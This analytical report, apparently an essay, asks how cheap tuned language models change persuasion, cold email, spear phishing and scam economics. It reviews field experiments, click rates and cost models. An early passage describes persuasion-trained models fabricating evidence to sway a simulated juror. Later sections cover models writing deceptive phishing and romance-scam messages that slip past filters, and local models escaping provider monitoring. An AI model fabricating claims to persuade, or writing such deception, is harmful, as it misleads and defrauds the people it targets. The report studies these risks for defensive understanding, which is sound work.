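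The juror began with a 10 per cent belief in conviction. Before training, three messages from Qwen3 4B raised this by 49 percentage points, and three from Qwen3 8B raised it by 37. After training, each model raised it by 86 points of a possible 90. Training also increased the evidence they invented from about one piece per case to more than six. The models became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deception.

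Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising misleading and coercive tactics, but this also made the models less persuasive. The best results came from first tuning the models on honest examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The small models then balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. As in the political study, the small models caught up with help from a larger one.

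False claims may help less in persuading people than in persuading a simulated juror. Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information in some conversations, and this did not make it more persuasive. Yet the more persuasive settings in their study usually produced less accurate claims. Selection by the reward model cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with those instructions and fewer than 10 without them. The researchers think the errors are probably a by-product of including more information.

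### What carries over to a first email

Outcome-based training suits cold email in that the sender can record the result of every message, but each message provides little data. Each text in Meta's training pairs had at least 2,000 views, which would produce about 60 clicks at a 3 per cent rate. A personalised email has one reader, who usually ignores it. If a sender collected as many emails as there were conversations behind the political reward model, a 6 per cent response rate would yield about 3,400 replies. A busy sales platform could gather far more, but a newcomer could not. They could start by testing subject lines, since many recipients can receive the same one.

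The most persuasive political conversations are a poor model for a first email because they worked by giving paid participants a great deal of information. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey, and strangers who receive a cold email will tolerate even less. *Towards an Effective Organization-Wide Bulk Email System* (2023) cites an analysis of 30 marketing campaigns in which longer emails had lower response rates. The campaigns may have differed in other ways, but a first email is clearly too short for 25 factual claims.

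The advantage of conversation does not apply to a first email either, because a cold emailer gets it only after the recipient replies. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. Conversation matters more for agentic outreach, where rewarding each step may help. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, a method that measured the listener's beliefs after every turn beat training on the final outcome alone.

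The small effect of personalisation in the political study, a gain of under half a point in agreement, is harder to apply to email. The models used people's stated opinions and demographic details to argue about an issue the researchers had chosen. A salesperson also uses personal information to decide whether the product is relevant to the recipient, so this result is weak evidence about the value of researching a sales prospect.

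The outcome used for training may matter as much as the training method. Security scanners click links automatically, so a reward model trained on raw clicks could learn to prefer pushy emails if those emails trigger more scans. Replies are a better target, but only if someone first removes the complaints. Otherwise, a model whose invented facts provoke angry replies could learn to invent more.

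## What happens when a small tuned model writes deceptive email to real people?

The emails in the SuperAGI study came from real companies selling real products. Phishing emails take similar skills to write, but the sender uses a false identity to get a click, a password or a payment. Generic phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails as training, which lets researchers count how many people respond without anyone losing money.

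*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used such an exercise to test nearly the same recipe as Bhola and colleagues. Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, wrote the emails. The researchers used LoRA to tune it on example emails that GPT-4o had written to fictitious people. They wanted the model to stick to the task, because smaller open models had often struggled to write well-structured emails that suited the context. They did not train it on which emails drew clicks.

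Other open-weight models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, summarised what a web search had found about each recipient. One preparatory step required an answer in a strict format, which Gemma 3 12B produced in 99 per cent of trials and Gemma 3 1B in only 9 per cent. However, Llama 3.2 1B succeeded in all of its first hundred trials. In the SuperAGI campaigns, Llama 3.2 1B failed while Gemma 3 1B kept up, so the weaknesses of 1B models seem to depend on the model and the task as well as on size.

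### The exercise

The recipients were 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, whose security office regularly runs phishing exercises. The web search found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these people received a personalised email written by the tuned model, and 100 received one written by a human expert. The other 3,731 employees could receive only generic phishing. Half got a fake password reset adapted from an earlier exercise, and half got a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

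| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, tuned model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4 |
| Personalised, human expert | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2 |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7 |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1 |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the tuned model, but they divided its clicks by emails sent, whereas for the other three groups they divided by emails delivered. This error slightly understates the tuned model's click rate.

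Clicking the link opened a page that explained the exercise and how to recognise phishing, so the experiment measured only the first step of an attack. Some people who click a link would stop before typing a password.

The university's administration, its elected staff council and the data protection officers of both institutions approved the study. The training was compulsory, so the staff did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. The staff council required click records to be anonymous so that nobody could face consequences at work for clicking. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content. They deleted the personal data afterwards and did not publish their code.

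All staff received training material and a warning a week before the first phishing email. The warning told them to delete suspicious messages and not to click, even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues argue that the click rates are therefore a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve. However, the university had set its spam filter to let through everything from the sending server. A real attacker would lose some messages to filtering, so their click rate could be above or below 10 per cent.

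The researchers also report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails it was tested on. They do not explain how they ran this test alongside the whitelisting. If the filter judged only the text, the result shows that the emails read like ordinary correspondence, but not how the filter treats messages from a sender it has never seen. The researchers note that the repeated sender names in their campaign could have given the filter a reliable pattern to catch.

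### Did personalisation almost triple the clicks?

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that personalised phishing by language models "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, and elsewhere they give the factor as 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, gives it as three in the subtitle and 2.4 in the text.

The factor of 2.74 comes from dividing the click rate for all personalised emails, 10.8 per cent, by the rate for all generic ones, 3.9 per cent. The first figure includes the human expert's emails, which did much better than the model's. Without them, the ratio is 2.6.

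A larger problem is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, but 85 per cent of the delivered generic emails went to people with none. These people may have been harder to reach for reasons unrelated to the text, for instance because some rarely read their mail or had left. Generic emails could not be delivered to 17 per cent of the people with no public information, compared with 9 per cent of those with some.

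The researchers had randomly chosen 600 people with public information to receive the generic emails. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9 per cent. Among people without public information, the rate was 3.6 per cent. People with public information clicked at about 1.6 times the rate of those without it, although both groups received the same two generic emails.

The fair comparison is between the tuned model's emails and these 547 controls:

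ratio = (330 / 3,177) / (32 / 547) = 10.4% / 5.9% = 1.8

The uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of clicks in the control group. For a clicks among n recipients in one group and b among m in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

This gives 0.18, and a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of 1.2 to 2.5. The advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is probably closer to double than triple.

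Even this ratio may partly reflect the emails' subjects rather than personalisation. The personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, proposals to collaborate and other academic business, which many people would rather open than a password reset or a survey. The password reset also resembled those in two exercises in 2024, when 5.3 and 7.0 per cent of recipients clicked, so staff had some practice at spotting it. The tuned model's emails drew 2.1 times as many clicks as the password-reset control but only 1.5 times as many as the survey control. The interval for the second ratio runs from just under 1 to 2.4. A cleaner test would have included the same kind of invitation without the personal details.

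### When more information meant fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the software wrote about them. The table below combines the results for the two generic emails. Each generic figure is based on about 180 people and 10 to 12 clicks, so the ratios are rough.

| Length of profile | Tuned model (% clicked) | Generic emails (% clicked) | Ratio |
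|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |

People with long profiles clicked on the personalised emails about half as often as the others did, and barely more often than they would have clicked on generic ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since more information should allow a more convincing message.

Their explanation is that the models handled plentiful information badly. With a short profile, the emails stuck closely to the few known facts, while with a long one they paraphrased more and drifted from the subject. The measurements support this only weakly, because the differences seem too small to explain a halved click rate. The typical email reused 17 per cent of the words in a long profile, compared with 18 per cent for shorter ones. The most frequent words in the email had little or no overlap with those in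 the profile in 70 per cent of emails based on long profiles, compared with 62 to 65 per cent of the rest.

Differences among the recipients may be a better explanation. Profile length was not random, and people with a large presence on a university's web pages are often established academics. They get many invitations from conferences they have never heard of, and may have learned to ignore them. They clicked on the generic emails about as often as anyone else, so any extra caution was mainly about this kind of message. Long profiles may also have mixed up people with similar names, which the researchers say happened occasionally.

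Either way, gathering more facts about individuals did not help the sender. The Utrecht thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, found the same.

### How much better was the human expert?

The human expert's emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks as the model's. With 99 recipients, the expert's true click rate could be between 17 and 34 per cent, but even the low end is well above the model's 10.4 per cent. This comparison is fairer than the one with generic phishing because the researchers chose the expert's recipients at random from everyone with public information, and the expert used the same kinds of public sources and the same sender identities as the model. But one senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote all 100 emails, and a less practised writer might have done worse.

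The expert spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each recipient, nearly 12 hours in all. The models took about 45 seconds per person on one data-centre graphics card. Czybik and colleagues estimate that the 4,010 emails cost $0.03 each, or $120 in total, including $20 for web searches. Writing took 11 of the 50 hours of computing. The rest went on reading web pages, compiling profiles and choosing a sender, so a smaller writing model would have saved little.

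The researchers think the quality of the profiles was the main limit on the model's emails. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial with consenting participants. This fits the SuperAGI results, in which the small models lagged further behind in web research than in writing. Using a frontier model for the research might therefore close part of the gap to the human expert, although nobody has tested this on real recipients.

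The exercise doesn't show how close the tuned model came to a frontier model, because no frontier model wrote personalised emails for it. The researchers also sent no emails from Phi-4 before tuning, so, as in the SuperAGI study, the effect of tuning on recipients wasn't measured. They chose the tuned Phi-4 based on ratings from ten volunteers, who judged samples from several models without knowing which model had written them.

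### A frontier model and 101 volunteers

A second experiment did use a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received adapted ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked. The click rate was 54 per cent for both fully automated emails from Claude and emails written by human experts. It was 56 per cent when people checked and corrected Claude's emails before sending, so human review brought no clear benefit.

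In phishing experiments, a frontier model reached 54 per cent and a small tuned model 10 per cent. Almost everything else about the experiments differed too, so the results do not show that the frontier model is five times as good at phishing.

The volunteers were mostly students and researchers who had signed up for a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They had been told to expect targeted marketing emails, which gave them a reason to open unfamiliar messages and follow the links. The staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, had been warned about phishing and told not to click. The volunteers had also given their university and field at sign-up, which made it easier for the software to find the right person. It compiled an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88 per cent of cases.

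Even experiments by overlapping teams can have very different baselines. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study led by Heiding, 19 to 28 per cent of the control group clicked, about twice the rate in the newer study. The click rate was 30 to 44 per cent for emails from GPT-4 and 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. Comparing raw rates across the two experiments would suggest, implausibly, that human phishing experts became much worse in about a year.

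Dividing by the control group's rate removes some of this problem, but the groups in the newer study are too small for the result to mean much. Claude's emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks as the spam, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 14, which overlaps the interval of 1.2 to 2.5 for the tuned model in Braunschweig. The two studies also used different control emails.

The human benchmarks are not comparable either. In Braunschweig the expert wrote a separate message for each person. Heiding and colleagues wrote one text about a research project spanning several disciplines and sent it to everyone in the group, adding each recipient's name. A formatting mistake also turned a long block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38 per cent). The difference could easily be chance, but it makes the overall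 click rate of 54 per cent an unreliable estimate of what human experts can do. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between Claude and the experts is 28 points either way, so Claude may have matched them or been far better or far worse.

Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email to use commercial models for both research and writing, compared with three cents for the open models in Braunschweig. The comparison is rough because the amount of research per person differed, but the saving is far smaller than the 16-fold to 167-fold savings that the SuperAGI figures imply. Small models may therefore attract phishers mainly because of secrecy rather than price.

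### Open and commercial models on the same task

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) gave five open and commercial models the same task of writing phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The models wrote 17,916 emails, and the researchers sent none of them. Two of the models were open-weight: Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3.3, which Meta released only at 70 billion parameters. Neither was tuned for the task.

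Three other language models judged each email on eight qualities, answering yes or no for each, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the pass rates for three of the qualities.

| Model | Emails written | Persuasive (%) | Personalised (%) | Credible sender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,634 | 99.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3,959 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,423 | 97.5 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
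| Gemma 7B | 5,045 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4,855 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 57.3 |

Gemma came close to the commercial models on persuasiveness, but Llama, which is about ten times larger, did not. Parameter count was again a poor guide to performance. But persuasiveness was scored yes or no, and nearly every email passed, so the score cannot separate a good email from an excellent one. Gemma's emails might have drawn far fewer clicks than GPT-4's despite similar scores.

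Both open models trailed on sender credibility. Llama often signed its emails with a hobby nickname and no organisation. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two people checked the judges' labels on 150 emails and agreed with 97.75 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were about sender credibility, so the judges probably misjudged it in at least 9 per cent of those emails. In Braunschweig the researchers supplied the sender identities, which would have hidden this weakness in the tuned model.

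The models could also decline to write when they found too little to work with, and did so at very different rates. Gemini wrote fewer than a third as many emails as Gemma, presumably for the people who were easiest to write about, which would have raised its average. An attacker who can choose among the results may care more about the number of usable emails than the average. Gemma produced about 3,000 emails with a credible sender, and GPT-4 about 2,300.

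The researchers also compared the generated emails with real phishing from a reporting database. The judges rated only 33 per cent of the real emails persuasive and 9 per cent personalised. Phishing that people have recognised and reported is likely to be cruder than phishing in general, so the comparison probably overstates the models' advantage.

In a related survey, 70 people rated either generated or real phishing emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. The generated ones averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. People who saw the generated phishing gave genuine business emails an average of 3.11, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious than ordinary mail. However, none of these readers was the intended target, and they could not check whether the details were true. The emails typically included one or two true facts about the target and invented most of the other names and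 organisations.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer open models may have closed the gap in credibility. The models also differ in more than size, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size as a comparison within one model family could.

### What each personal detail adds

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) measured how convincing a model's phishing emails are when it has more information about the recipient. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

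| Information available to the model | Average rating | Would open the link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9 |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4 |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3 |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0 |

On average, each level added 2.4 points to the rating (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.5). The share of people who would open the link was clearly higher than at the first level only when the model had information about a coworker and a project. Adding job responsibilities to the name and job title did not change that share.

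The participants themselves had supplied the details about the coworker and the project. An outsider might not find such details by searching the web, and the software in Braunschweig could use only public information. The most useful information in this survey may therefore be unavailable to many mass campaigns, though not to someone who has already broken into a colleague's mailbox.

The share who would open the link rose by a factor of 1.35 from the lowest level to the highest. That is smaller than the 1.8 in Braunschweig, but the lowest level already named the person's workplace, so the survey had no fully generic email. People who know they are judging phishing may also answer differently from how they would act in a busy inbox. The survey is better evidence about which details matter than about how many people would click.

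The participants' explanations suggest why long profiles might not help. They mentioned personal details 220 times as a reason to believe an email and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. Details usually raised doubts when they were wrong or vague, or didn't fit the person's job. One participant noticed that an email mentioned lesson plans they hadn't written, and another noticed a reference to an events team that didn't exist. The model made these errors even though the participants had given it correct information. A small model working from a web search has more opportunities to make errors, and each extra detail gives the recipient another chance to notice one.

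Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, while more chose simply to delete it. If staff behave the same way at work, a personalised campaign could run longer before the security team hears about it.

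## What does cheaper persuasion change for spammers and fraudsters?

In the phishing experiments, researching a stranger and writing a tailored email cost three or four cents. How much that helps a spammer or fraudster depends on the other costs of reaching each person and on how many people respond:

cost per reply = (writing cost + all other costs per recipient) / response rate

The other costs include addresses, sending domains, accounts and human time.

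### Which model gives the cheapest replies?

Based on the campaign figures from Bhola and colleagues, if the other costs are zero, a reply costs $2.79 with Claude 4 Sonnet, $0.11 with the fully tuned Gemma 3 12B, $0.06 with the 4B model and $0.02 with the 1B. The small models' advantage shrinks as the other costs rise, because a sender with a low response rate has to contact more people to get each reply and pays those costs for every person contacted.

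| Cost per reply when other costs per recipient are: | $0 | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.10 | $1 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | $2.79 | $2.93 | $3.20 | $4.18 | $16.68 | $72.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B (full) | $0.11 | $0.26 | $0.57 | $1.65 | $15.49 | $77.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B (full) | $0.06 | $0.22 | $0.55 | $1.70 | $16.45 | $82.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B (full) | $0.02 | $0.21 | $0.59 | $1.91 | $18.89 | $94.36 |

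Suppose a cheap model has writing cost w1 and response rate r1, and a dearer model has w2 and a higher rate r2. The dearer model gives cheaper replies once the other costs per recipient exceed

(r1 × w2 − r2 × w1) / (r2 − r1)

The 4B model becomes cheaper than the 1B at 1.4 cents and the 12B becomes cheaper than the 4B at 5.1 cents, but Claude becomes cheaper than the 12B only at $1.79. GPT-4.1, which is not in the table, would be the cheapest between $1.67 and $1.96.

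These thresholds are only illustrations, because most of the differences in response rate used to calculate them are within sampling error. Claude's lead over the 12B model could plausibly be as large as 2.3 percentage points, in which case Claude would overtake the smaller model at 54 cents. If the two models are equally good, Claude would never overtake it.

A sender with a fixed budget and unlimited addresses wants the lowest cost per reply, and may rationally choose a model below the 3B threshold that Bhola and colleagues propose. The fully tuned Llama 3.2 1B did very badly in campaigns, but its writing cost would still be about 4 cents per reply. Its total cost per reply would be lower than the 4B model's as long as other costs stay below about 0.13 cents per recipient.

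Unlike a spammer, a company selling equipment to 2,000 hospitals cannot replace the recipients who ignore it. It should pay for a better model whenever the extra replies are worth more than the extra writing cost. Claude costs 19.4 cents more per lead than the 12B model and draws 0.7 more replies per hundred leads, so the extra cost is worth paying if a reply is worth more than about $28. Many business sales are worth far more than that. On these figures, the smallest models suit spammers better than they suit honest companies with expensive products and short lists of customers.

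### The case that AI makes new targets profitable

Heiding and colleagues used the results of their experiment with 101 volunteers to estimate what phishing earns. They multiply the payoff from a successful attack by the click rate and by the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, then subtract the costs. Their estimate of profit per hour amounts to

emails per hour × (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email) − hourly wage

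The wage represents what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job. Heiding and colleagues used the global average of $2.25 an hour and the American average of $34.55. They took a payoff of $136 from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payoff, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6 per cent (low), 2.35 per cent (medium) and 7.9 per cent (high).

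| | Human expert | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other cost per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Click rate | 54% | 54% |
| Hourly profit, low conversion | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| Hourly profit, medium conversion | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| Hourly profit, high conversion | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The profits in the table assume the global average wage. At the American wage, the human expert loses money at every conversion rate, while automated phishing loses money only at the lowest. One cent of the cost per email pays for new sending domains, since spam filters start blocking domains that attackers overuse. The other four cents of the automated cost pay for the AI models.

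Heiding and colleagues say AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Their hourly figures imply a factor of about 36 at the high conversion rate and about 80 at the medium one. Neither ratio means much, because the human expert's profit is so close to zero that a small change in any assumption would change the ratio greatly. The AI and the expert had the same click rate, so nearly all the benefit comes from sending 60 emails an hour instead of two.

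Automation's advantage is much smaller with the click rates from the larger Braunschweig exercise, which were 10.4 per cent for the tuned model and 24.2 per cent for the human expert, who needed only seven minutes per recipient. With those figures, the medium conversion rate and the global wage, the same formula gives about $15 an hour for the automated attacker and $4 for the expert, a factor of 3.4.

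An attacker also has to recover the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours and $16,120. That would take about 2,800 targets at the high conversion rate, 9,900 at the medium rate and 46,000 at the low rate. With the Braunschweig click rate, the medium figure rises to about 66,000, which is a lot for one criminal working alone but not for a group that sells its tools to others.

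The estimates leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look too profitable. The omission affects automated attacks more because they produce many more clicks per hour. Sixty emails an hour at a 54 per cent click rate yield 32 clicks. If each click took five minutes of someone's time, the automated attacker's medium profit would fall from $98 an hour to about $25, while the expert's would fall from $1.20 to about $0.90.

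The conversion rates borrowed from legitimate marketing are probably the weakest assumption. A shopper who clicks on an advertisement may already want the product, whereas someone who clicks on a phishing link still has to miss every warning sign on the next page. But typing a password costs the victim nothing at the time, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Heiding and colleagues also note that the profits may not last, since people and organisations will adapt.

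### The case that writing was never the bottleneck

Ordinary spam was a poor business long before language models, and bad writing was only part of the reason. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites, which let them count would-be customers without sending extra spam or taking anyone's money.

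Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million. A pharmacy's affiliate would have kept only about half the revenue, so Kanich and colleagues calculated that paying for delivery would be profitable only if it were 20 times cheaper. They suspected that the botnet's operators were selling the drugs themselves, which would let them avoid paying the retail price for sending spam. They estimated that the whole botnet could have made sales of about $3.5 million a year.

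At those returns, tailoring each message would cost far more than it earned. Writing to a million people with Gemma 3 1B costs $1,200 on the SuperAGI figures, around 150 times what the pharmacy emails earned. That price covers research and several messages per person, so a single email would cost less. Even at a tenth of the price, tailoring would have to multiply sales by 15 to cover its cost, and in Braunschweig it roughly doubled clicks. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, but the rate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. A spammer can also ask a model for one good text and send it to everyone at almost no extra cost, but this changes little for a spammer who already had a good text.

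Spear phishing has different economics. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from attacks that take effort for each person. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, an attacker who spends time on individuals has to choose victims who are worth much more than average, and must be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible, but the attacker has to ignore nearly everyone else. Herley suggests this is one reason so many careless internet users come to no harm, because most of them never experience most attacks.

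*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing the name might occasionally get an attacker into the owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Language models reduce this kind of cost. The Braunschweig expert needed seven minutes per person, so researching and writing to a million people would take nearly 117,000 hours. That would cost about $4 million at the American wage in Heiding and colleagues' analysis and $260,000 at the global one. The models would do it for $30,000, at three cents per person. That is less than a hundredth of the cost of American labour, but only about a ninth of the cost of the cheap labour that organised fraud already uses. The expert's emails also drew more than twice as many clicks as the models' did, so if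 a gang's cheap workers wrote as well as the expert, switching to models would cut its cost per click less than fourfold.

The two positions are therefore mostly about different attacks. A pharmacy spammer earning thousandths of a cent per email gains little from tailoring, and a criminal pursuing one rich executive could always justify writing by hand. The new opportunity is in targets between these extremes, whose expected revenue of a few cents or a few dollars used to be too little to justify researching them.

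Finding the right targets could matter as much as writing to them. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, another of Herley's papers, argues that criminals who attack ordinary internet users need either scalable attacks or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population. A model that can summarise a person's public profile might help with both. The experiments so far provide little evidence about finding targets, because the researchers chose the recipients and included all of them in the results.

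### When a model also answers the replies

A fraudster's work often starts when somebody replies. In the advance-fee scam, the sender promises a share of a fortune and then asks for a series of payments to release it. Many of these emails tell an implausible story, and Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why that might be deliberate. The scammer has to correspond at length with each respondent, and most will drop out before paying. An absurd email loses him some victims, but it also deters sceptics who would have wasted his time.

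Herley treats the scammer's choice as a classification problem, with false positives (people he pursues for nothing) and false negatives (victims he never approaches). Let d be the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everybody is profitable if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scammer who attacks everyone must gain at least 99 times as much from a victim as a failure costs him to avoid losing money. If the share who would pay is too low for him to break even this way, he has to be selective, and he may end up attacking only a small fraction of the people who would have paid. In Herley's analysis, a tenfold fall in that share can cut the number of victims the scammer finds a thousandfold.

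A model that answers the replies reduces C. Suppose a far-fetched email draws 100 replies, 10 of them from people who will eventually pay $2,000, and a plausible email draws 1,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will pay. If each reply takes $30 of labour, the far-fetched email earns $17,000 and the plausible one only $10,000. If a model handles each reply for $1, answering people who will never pay costs much less, so the plausible email earns $39,000 and the far-fetched one $19,900.

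If it cost little to reply to recipients who respond, fraudsters would therefore have a reason to write better first emails, as well as the means. Recipients would lose one of the more reliable signs of a scam. Herley also suggests that defenders could reduce scammers' profits by deliberately creating false positives, for instance by answering emails with no intention of paying. That tactic would be much less effective if a machine handled the scammer's replies.

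Small models may not be good enough at handling replies, since most of them gained less than the frontier models when the SuperAGI test moved from single emails to campaigns. But a sender could use a small model for the first email and a larger one for the few people who reply. If handling each reply cost 20 cents, which is what Claude's whole campaign cost per lead, replies would add about 1.2 cents per recipient at a 6 per cent response rate.

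*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence that models can keep up a deceptive relationship. Gressel and colleagues compared a language model with human operators in a small, blinded, week-long trial. At the end, 46 per cent of participants complied with the model's request, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. Participants had no money at stake. They had also agreed to the conversations beforehand, so the trial did not test whether a model could start such a relationship with a cold message.

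Better conversation also doesn't change the last step of the crime, getting the money out. Herley notes that criminals may steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they need to recruit and manage money mules, people who move stolen funds through their own accounts. If the supply of mules limits how much a gang can steal, ten times as many willing victims will not bring in ten times as much money. The extra victims would mostly let the gang concentrate on the most profitable ones.

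### Price or control?

The price advantage of small local models is shrinking quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

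Claude 4 Sonnet cost 20 cents per lead when Bhola and colleagues submitted their study in August 2025. If the price of that level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since then, the same quality would cost about 0.7 cents in December 2026, roughly what the 12B model cost in the study. If the price has fallen fivefold a year, it would be 2.3 cents. Claude's level of performance would then be more cost-effective than the 12B model once other costs passed about 15 cents per recipient, compared with $1.79 at the study's prices.

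This projection depends on several assumptions. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and nobody has tracked the price of a given response rate. Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, by about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Small models have presumably become cheaper to run too, because both the hardware and the models have improved. Still, the 16-fold to 167-fold savings in the SuperAGI study are a poor guide to what a sender would save today.

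Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes from the same data that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier developers keep cutting the price of any given level of performance. The argument is sound for customers who want cheap text, but fraudsters have another reason to run the model themselves.

A company that sells access to a model can monitor it for fraud and give records to the police. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue that models people tune and run locally are difficult to audit. They report that an 8B model on a MacBook writes a 200-word email in about 20 seconds. At that rate, one laptop could write about 4,300 emails a day, which is enough for spear phishing but far too few for a campaign on the scale of the Storm botnet.

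Monitoring can be counted as a cost per recipient. If a provider closes a fraudster's account after every 1,000 messages and a replacement costs $20, each message costs an extra 2 cents, nearly three times the 12B model's writing cost per lead. If better detection closes accounts after 100 messages, the extra cost rises to 20 cents. A local model avoids this cost, although the accounts that send the emails can still be closed. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company requires buying less hardware than running one locally, but leaves records on the company's computers.

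Control over the model matters most when the training data are incriminating. Iofinova and colleagues worry mainly about models that imitate a particular person. In the Panza experiments, fewer than 100 emails were enough to copy someone's style, and criminals have already published large collections of private mail after ransomware attacks. A fraudster could train a local model on a stolen mailbox and write to the owner's colleagues in the owner's style. Uploading the same mailbox to a commercial service would leave evidence with a company that has good reason to report it.

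Honest senders also value control, for instance to keep customer data inside the company, so using a local model is not a sign of bad intent.

### What abuse has actually appeared?

The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote 51 per cent of the spam its systems caught in April 2025. For business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment, the share was 14 per cent. The researchers trained their detector on the assumption that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Errors in the detector could move both figures, but the gap between them is large. If criminals mainly used AI to tailor emails carefully, one would expect the share to be higher for business email compromise, which depends on knowing the target.

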